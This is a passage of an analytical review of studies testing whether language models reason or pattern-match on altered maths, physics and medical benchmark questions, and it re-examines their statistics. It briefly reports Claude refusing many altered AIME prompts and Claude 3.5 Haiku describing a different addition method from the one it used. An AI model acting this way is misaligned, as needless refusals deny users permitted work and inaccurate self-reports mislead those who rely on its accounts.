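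The team also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on problems of this kind. After training on problems without irrelevant details, it produced fully correct solutions to 82 percent of new problems without such details, but only 36 percent of new problems with them. Training on problems with many irrelevant details raised its score on new problems with such details to 78 percent and left its score on those without them at 82 percent.

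This fits Mirzadeh and colleagues' suggestion that models struggle because their training problems contained only necessary information. But it also gives reason to doubt their pessimism about further training, at least for familiar kinds of problems. On problems with more steps than any in its training, the same model scored only 19 percent when there were irrelevant details.

Larger models from 2025 had similar trouble with ordinary school problems. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a test of school maths in Bangla, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20 percent when the questions included two irrelevant details.

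### How people handle irrelevant numbers

The evidence on whether irrelevant details distract people is mixed, and it comes from different problems than those used to test models. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews psychological research on distraction but leaves a direct comparison of people and models on its own test to future work.

Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, gave 444 Dutch pupils in the third to sixth grades word problems with and without an irrelevant number. In one, pupils had to work out how many contestants finish a cycling race if 684 contestants from 10 countries take part and 248 drop out. Hickendorff expected the extra number to make the problems harder, particularly for younger pupils, but found no difference in any grade.

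The review *Word problems* reports that extra information lowers students' accuracy because they believe they should use every number in a problem.

The type of detail may explain the difference. The 10 countries are a descriptive detail that doesn't suggest a calculation, like the numbers in Qu and Gomes's neutral clauses. The models lost a few points on such clauses and the pupils apparently lost none, so the pupils may have been less affected by this type of detail. Researchers would have to give people the kiwi problem to find out whether they would also subtract the small kiwis.

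Hickendorff also describes how experienced pupils learn the "rules of the game" of word problems. If Brian lives 17 km from school and Sylvia 8 km, pupils tend to answer that the two live 9 km apart, without considering that they might live on opposite sides of the school. A similar rule is that every number in a problem is needed to solve it.

This makes it harder to separate the two explanations of the kiwi answer. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis may be following a convention of school maths, which would be both a sensible guess about what the questioner wants and a pattern learned from many similar problems.

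### The connection to the modest drop

The losses caused by irrelevant clauses are better evidence of fragility than the modest drop on ordinary variants, even if ambiguity exaggerated those losses in the Apple paper. They may also make it more plausible that pattern matching caused part of the modest drop. It is reasonable to suspect this of a model like Phi-3-mini, which lost 63 points because of one irrelevant clause.

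But the ordinary variants contain no irrelevant clauses, and a model's drop on them poorly predicts how it handles such clauses. GPT-4o had practically no drop on the ordinary variants, and o1-mini scored 1.5 points higher on them than on the original questions, yet an irrelevant clause lowered their scores by 31.8 and 28.5 points. GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview both dropped 3.3 points on the ordinary variants, but an irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by another 37.6 points, more than twice as much as it lowered o1-preview's.

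## Newer models on harder maths and science questions

The Apple experiment used school maths questions and models from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have since tested stronger models on altered competition problems, physics exercises and medical questions. Some of the drops they found are much larger than those in GSM-Symbolic, but a larger drop is not always better evidence of pattern matching.

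### Simple and hard changes to competition problems

A model that copies the steps of familiar solutions should do worst when a question looks familiar but needs a different method. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MATH-Perturb* with 279 problems from the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, and a second annotator checked every answer. Both versions make equally small changes to the wording, but the old method still works in the simple version, as in GSM-Symbolic, and fails in the hard one.

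In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are picked at random. The solver must find the probability that the three sit in a row. Of the 120 ways to pick three people, 10 give three in a row, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. This means the three must still sit in a row, but with the second presenter in the middle. When three people sit in a row, the second presenter is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that the three must sit in a row but did not account for the order, and answered 1/12.

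Hard changes test for pattern matching more directly than new names and numbers do. A model can solve the simple version by copying the old steps, so a correct answer there doesn't show whether it copied or reasoned. On the hard version, copying those steps leads to a particular wrong answer that researchers can look for.

The table gives the accuracy of five of the 18 models and the average of all 18. The drops are in percentage points from accuracy on the original problems.

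| Model | Original (%) | Simple (%) | Hard (%) | Drop, simple | Drop, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | −0.7 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 5.0 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 6.1 | 25.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.2 | 28.7 | 14.3 | −2.5 | 11.8 |
| Average of 18 models | 54.0 | 51.5 | 34.1 | 2.5 | 19.9 |

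The *MATH-Perturb* abstract published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025 gives slightly different drops for o1-mini (16.5 points) and Gemini (12.9 points) because it compares the hard versions with the simple ones.

If we treat the two sets of problems as separate samples, the standard error of GPT-4o's drop is about 4 points in both comparisons. Its drop on the simple versions is then 1.2 standard errors, which would pass a one-standard-error rule but would not be significant at the 95 percent level. Its drop on the hard versions is almost 7 standard errors. Of the 18 models, 12 did worse on the simple versions, three did better and three scored the same.

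The simple versions also suggest that small drops may come from models having practised on the original problems. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from the part of MATH that its creators published for training, and 115 come from the test part. On average, the simple changes lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on the training problems and only 0.1 on the test problems. MetaMath-13B lost 25 points on the training problems, but the average drop without it is still 3.0. The hard changes lowered accuracy by 21 points on the training problems and 18 on the test problems, so familiarity with the exact problem explains little of that drop.

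### Errors that follow the old method

The hard versions are also harder to solve than the originals, often because they involve polynomials of a higher degree or numbers too large to allow trying every case. A reasoner would lose accuracy on them too, and there are no human scores for comparison. Huang and colleagues found many ordinary mistakes, such as algebra slips and missed cases, especially in the weaker models.

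To estimate how often errors came from reusing the old method, the researchers read 20 wrong answers from each model to hard versions of problems it had solved in an easier version. They attributed 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised techniques or assumptions that no longer applied. With samples this small, the 95 percent Wilson intervals run from about 22 to 61 percent for o1-mini and from 11 to 47 percent for Claude.

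o1-mini failed the hard version of 56 problems after solving an easier version. If 40 percent of those failures came from the old method, that would be about 22 problems, or half of the 44 by which its score fell. The rest of the drop needs no special explanation beyond the difficulty of the problems.

A cruder check, which doesn't require interpreting solutions, is to count how often a model's wrong answer is the correct answer to the original problem. This was true for 9 of the 60 hard problems that o1-mini got wrong and 14 of the 169 that GPT-4o got wrong. In nearly all these cases, the solution text differed from the model's solution to the original, so the model had ignored or misread the new condition rather than recited its earlier solution.

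But they didn't do so every time. When Huang and colleagues gave Claude the seating problem 20 times, it failed 10 times, and only 3 of those failures came from using the old condition.

The researchers also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped a great deal with the simple versions, raising Claude's accuracy from 58 to 83 percent. On the hard versions, Claude solved 57 problems it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved, while o1-mini newly solved 24 and newly failed 24.

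Huang and colleagues conclude that the old solution misled the models on the problems they lost. That is plausible, but o1-mini's answers vary between attempts, so some of its 24 losses would probably have occurred without the example. The old solution also helped more than it hurt. Nearly every model scored higher on the hard versions with the original problem in the prompt than with a random problem from the same subject, whereas blind copying should have lowered the scores.

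### University and olympiad problems

The Putnam competition for North American university students is even harder. For *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) collected all 1,051 of its problems from 1938 to 2024 and made five new versions of each. Four versions only rename the variables, for example from *r* and *h* to unrelated words, misleading words or strings of random letters. The fifth moves the problem to a different setting but keeps the plan of the proof.

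All 18 models lost accuracy. New names usually lowered accuracy only a little, while a new setting lowered it much more, even for the strongest models. When the researchers supplied the beginning of an expert's solution, models solved many of the renamed problems they had failed but few of those with a new setting. Hao and colleagues conclude that the main remaining weakness is transferring a plan to a changed situation.

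However, the same plan can be harder to carry out in a new setting. One problem is to find the best proportions of a buoy made partly of two cones. In the original, the best ratio of height to radius is 2√5/5. The new version has one cone and a different painted area, and its answer is the root of a cubic equation, about 1.55. The steps are the same, but the algebra is much messier, as with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. Another language model, o3, also helped write the new problems and judged whether they were sound, and people checked 10 percent of them by hand.

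*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 alterations to the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The leading models handled these changes well, except that Claude refused to answer many of the altered prompts. Open reasoning models lost up to 54 percent of their accuracy on average.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, November 2026) compared several kinds of changes to olympiad problems. Most, such as rewording a problem, renaming its variables or adding typing errors, keep the answer the same. One adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the right response is that no solution exists.

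The contradictory premise lowered accuracy by at least 25 points in 43 percent of cases across eight AI systems, while surface changes did so in 10 percent or fewer. These shares come from only seven problems, so they are very rough.

A larger test used 164 problems from the AMC, the competition that leads to the AIME, each with a human-verified contradiction. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a small open reasoning model, didn't point out the contradiction in any of 274 attempts, and in 44 percent of attempts it gave the answer to the original problem. Its true detection rate is very unlikely to exceed 3 percent, even if attempts at the same problem tend to have the same result. Qwen3.5-4B usually reached its 16,000-token limit without giving an answer.

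Giving the original answer to a problem that no longer has one looks like pattern matching, although a solver might also assume that the added premise was a mistake. To look for a link with familiarity, Ishraq and colleagues measured how easily Qwen could predict the text of each problem. Qwen pointed out contradictions less often in problems with more predictable text, with a rank correlation of 0.26 (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.39). Among problems of similar length, the correlation fell to 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.28) and was no longer significant at the 95 percent level, so length may explain part of the link.

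The study also shows that results depend heavily on the choice of problems. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model often failed MATH problems it had solved before when the team rewrote them for a different domain but kept their answers. Its accuracy fell by at least 25 points on 86 percent of those problems.

### Fixed and newly generated physics questions

An early physics result looks more dramatic than any in GSM-Symbolic. *SciEval* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested models on fixed science questions, mostly from a public question-and-answer website, and on 890 physics questions that scripts generated from formulas. GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 65.2 percent on the fixed physics questions and 25.8 percent on the generated ones. Each generated question had four options, so guessing would give about 25 percent.

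This 39-point gap doesn't measure how much of GPT-4's score came from leaked questions, because the generated questions aren't altered versions of the fixed ones. The fixed set includes questions of pure knowledge, such as how momentum can decrease, while the generated questions all require a calculation, such as finding the energy released by gas falling into a black hole of nine solar masses. For these scores, GPT-4 also had to name an option immediately, without any working.

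The table compares GPT-4's accuracy on the generated questions with its accuracy on only those fixed physics questions that require a calculation.

| Prompt | Fixed calculation questions (%) | Generated questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.7 | 25.8 |
| Step by step | 71.2 | 18.0 |
| Three worked examples | 57.8 | 51.0 |

With three worked examples, the gap shrinks to 6.8 points. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the generated questions may be harder. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 strangely did worse than guessing, while the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo scored 47.2 percent. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 often chose the wrong formula. Because the gap ranges from 7 to 53 points depending on the prompt, it can't measure how many questions had leaked.

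In *ABench-Physics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) changed the numbers in 100 existing physics questions and tested 15 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.5 points, and the smallest drop was 19. The team took this as a sign of superficial pattern matching.

The scoring rule accounts for at least part of the drop. Each question had three new versions, and a model got credit only if it solved all three. With its reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 percent of the original questions. Even if changing the numbers made no difference, a model with a 75 percent chance on every version of every question would solve all three versions only 42 percent of the time (0.75³). Gemini actually scored 53 percent.

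A real model is more consistent than that, since it solves some questions every time and others never. The rule lowers the score only on questions that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. For the rule to explain Gemini's whole drop of 22 points, nearly 60 of the 100 questions would have to be of this kind. That seems a lot, so the new numbers may have lowered accuracy too. Zhang, Ma and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The average score on the new versions would have been better evidence than the share of questions with three correct answers.

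### Recalled facts

Science questions differ from school maths because the solver usually needs facts that aren't in the question. The question about Sophie's toys requires only arithmetic on the numbers in the story, but one about a circuit or an infection also requires a formula, a constant or the usual treatment. A model that reasons well can therefore fail because it doesn't know the fact, and knowing it may leave hardly any reasoning to do.

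In *EngiBench* (2025), a test of engineering problems, minor changes in wording or numbers lowered the models' average accuracy from 82.9 to 81.5 percent. Supplying the necessary formulas, constants and unit conversions raised it to 85.5 percent, and rewriting the problems as pure mathematics raised it to 89.4 percent. Missing knowledge and the engineering context therefore seem to have lowered accuracy more than the minor changes did. The paper attributes the 1.4-point drop partly to memorised phrasing, but such a small drop is weak evidence for that.

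### Medical questions without the right option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered the answer options instead of the question. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a test made from medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each question and confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. The team then compared six models' answers to those 68 questions before and after the change.

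DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57 (8.8 percentage points), OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54 (16.2 points), and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29 (38.2 points). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, but the article's text and table differ on which model lost how much.

The published 95 percent intervals run from 2.7 to 18.9 points for DeepSeek-R1, from 10.8 to 29.7 for o3-mini and from 27.0 to 51.4 for Llama. They also contain an error, because their limits are all multiples of 1/74, not 1/68, and DeepSeek-R1's interval is centred on 10.8 points instead of 8.8. The team most likely calculated the intervals from a larger set of 74 questions and didn't update them.

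Each question has only one altered version, so we can't calculate a standard deviation across sets and have to compare DeepSeek-R1's drop with its standard error instead. If the two scores came from separate samples of 68 questions, the standard error would be 5.5 points and the drop would be 1.6 standard errors. The drop would then pass the one-standard-error level but fail the two-standard-error and 95 percent levels.

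However, the questions are the same before and after the change, so a paired test is better. Its result depends on how many questions the model newly failed and how many it newly solved, which the article doesn't report. We know only that these numbers differ by 6 and that the model newly solved at most 5, because it had failed only 5 of the original questions. The table shows four possible cases, with p-values from McNemar's exact test.

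| Newly failed | Newly solved | Standard error (points) | Drop in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 5 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 0.21 |

The drop exceeds one standard error in every case. It exceeds two standard errors only if the model newly solved at most one question, and it is significant at the 95 percent level by the exact test only if the model newly solved none. Bedi and colleagues may be right to call the drop significant, but a single question could change the result. The other five models' drops are significant regardless of how many questions each model newly solved.

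Even statistically significant drops can have more than one explanation. Bedi and colleagues assume that the clinical reasoning stays the same when the correct option is removed. But a solver can answer the original question by choosing the best option without being sure it is right, whereas the altered question requires enough confidence to reject every treatment or diagnosis on the list. That takes more knowledge, and doctors might find it harder too, but the researchers didn't test any doctors.

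The 32 questions that the clinician didn't approve support this objection. Presumably one of the remaining options became a reasonable answer once the best one was gone. For the other 68, one clinician judged that none of the remaining options was correct, but some of those options may still have been close.

A model may also have learned that "none of the other answers" is seldom correct in exams. Choosing a listed treatment for that reason would be a kind of pattern matching, and it would be dangerous in a hospital. Researchers could separate this bias from the added difficulty by putting the same option into questions where it is wrong, and giving both versions to doctors.

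### What models can do in late 2026

The most recent results in physics suggest that many low scores came from flaws in the tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine six widely used benchmarks. In one case, the automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) as the tension in a rope because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal to it. On three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the physicists reviewed 152 apparent failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and found that only four were real errors by the model.

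Experts wrote original questions for the other three benchmarks, so the models were less likely to have seen them. On CMT-Benchmark, 50 problems about the theory of solids and other condensed matter, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent after the physicists corrected the materials and removed one problem. On CritPt, which covers research-level physics, its official score was 32.3 percent on 70 challenges, and it scored 87.5 percent on the 54 that the team checked and kept.

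Some of the corrected scores are probably a little too high. For four of the six benchmarks, the team reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in every attempt of an earlier run, and removed the flawed ones. A flawed question that the model happened to get "right" would have stayed in. This problem doesn't apply to CMT-Benchmark, where almost all the questions stayed.

The audit is also a reason to be careful with altered questions, because someone who changes a problem can easily make it ambiguous or get the new answer wrong. These mistakes then count as drops in the model's accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked their templates for such mistakes, but few later studies had experts examine the models' wrong answers as thoroughly as Ansari and colleagues did.

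Ansari and colleagues report that by September 2026, leading models and the agents built around them had also contributed to proofs that settled longstanding conjectures, and had substantially improved known bounds on other problems.

A model that proves an open conjecture can't have memorised the proof, because none existed. Such a proof is much better evidence against mere recall than a high score on altered school problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues define reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. Proving an open conjecture is a novel goal, and the proof is valid only if its steps are logical.

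The models probably combined known techniques, as mathematicians usually do. If combining them into a correct proof of something new counts as pattern matching, then pattern matching is no longer an alternative to reasoning. But the finished proof doesn't show how the model found it, and the model's own account could be unreliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added two numbers in one way and described another.

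A proof also does not show how often a model fails on easy questions. Researchers publish the problems a model solved, but it may have failed on many others. They still need ordinary tests with altered questions to measure reliability.

Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants and the questions they came from. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.9 percent on the original questions to 96.6 percent on the variants. The model failed 18 variants whose originals it had solved, and solved 5 whose originals it had failed.

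Kutakh's significance test compares three ways of prompting the model, not the two sets of questions. If all 1,000 pairs were independent, McNemar's test would give the drop of 1.3 points a p-value of 0.01. But the variants come from 100 templates, about ten from each. A correlation of only 0.1 between pairs from the same template would make the drop borderline significant, with a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 2.6 points.

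With so few failures, a single question can affect the result. Haiku got 2 of the 11 variants of one question wrong. In the version that Kutakh prints, Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", and the solver has to find the total. It isn't clear whether the 40 should be subtracted from the 60 cannoli he bought or the 100 he now has.
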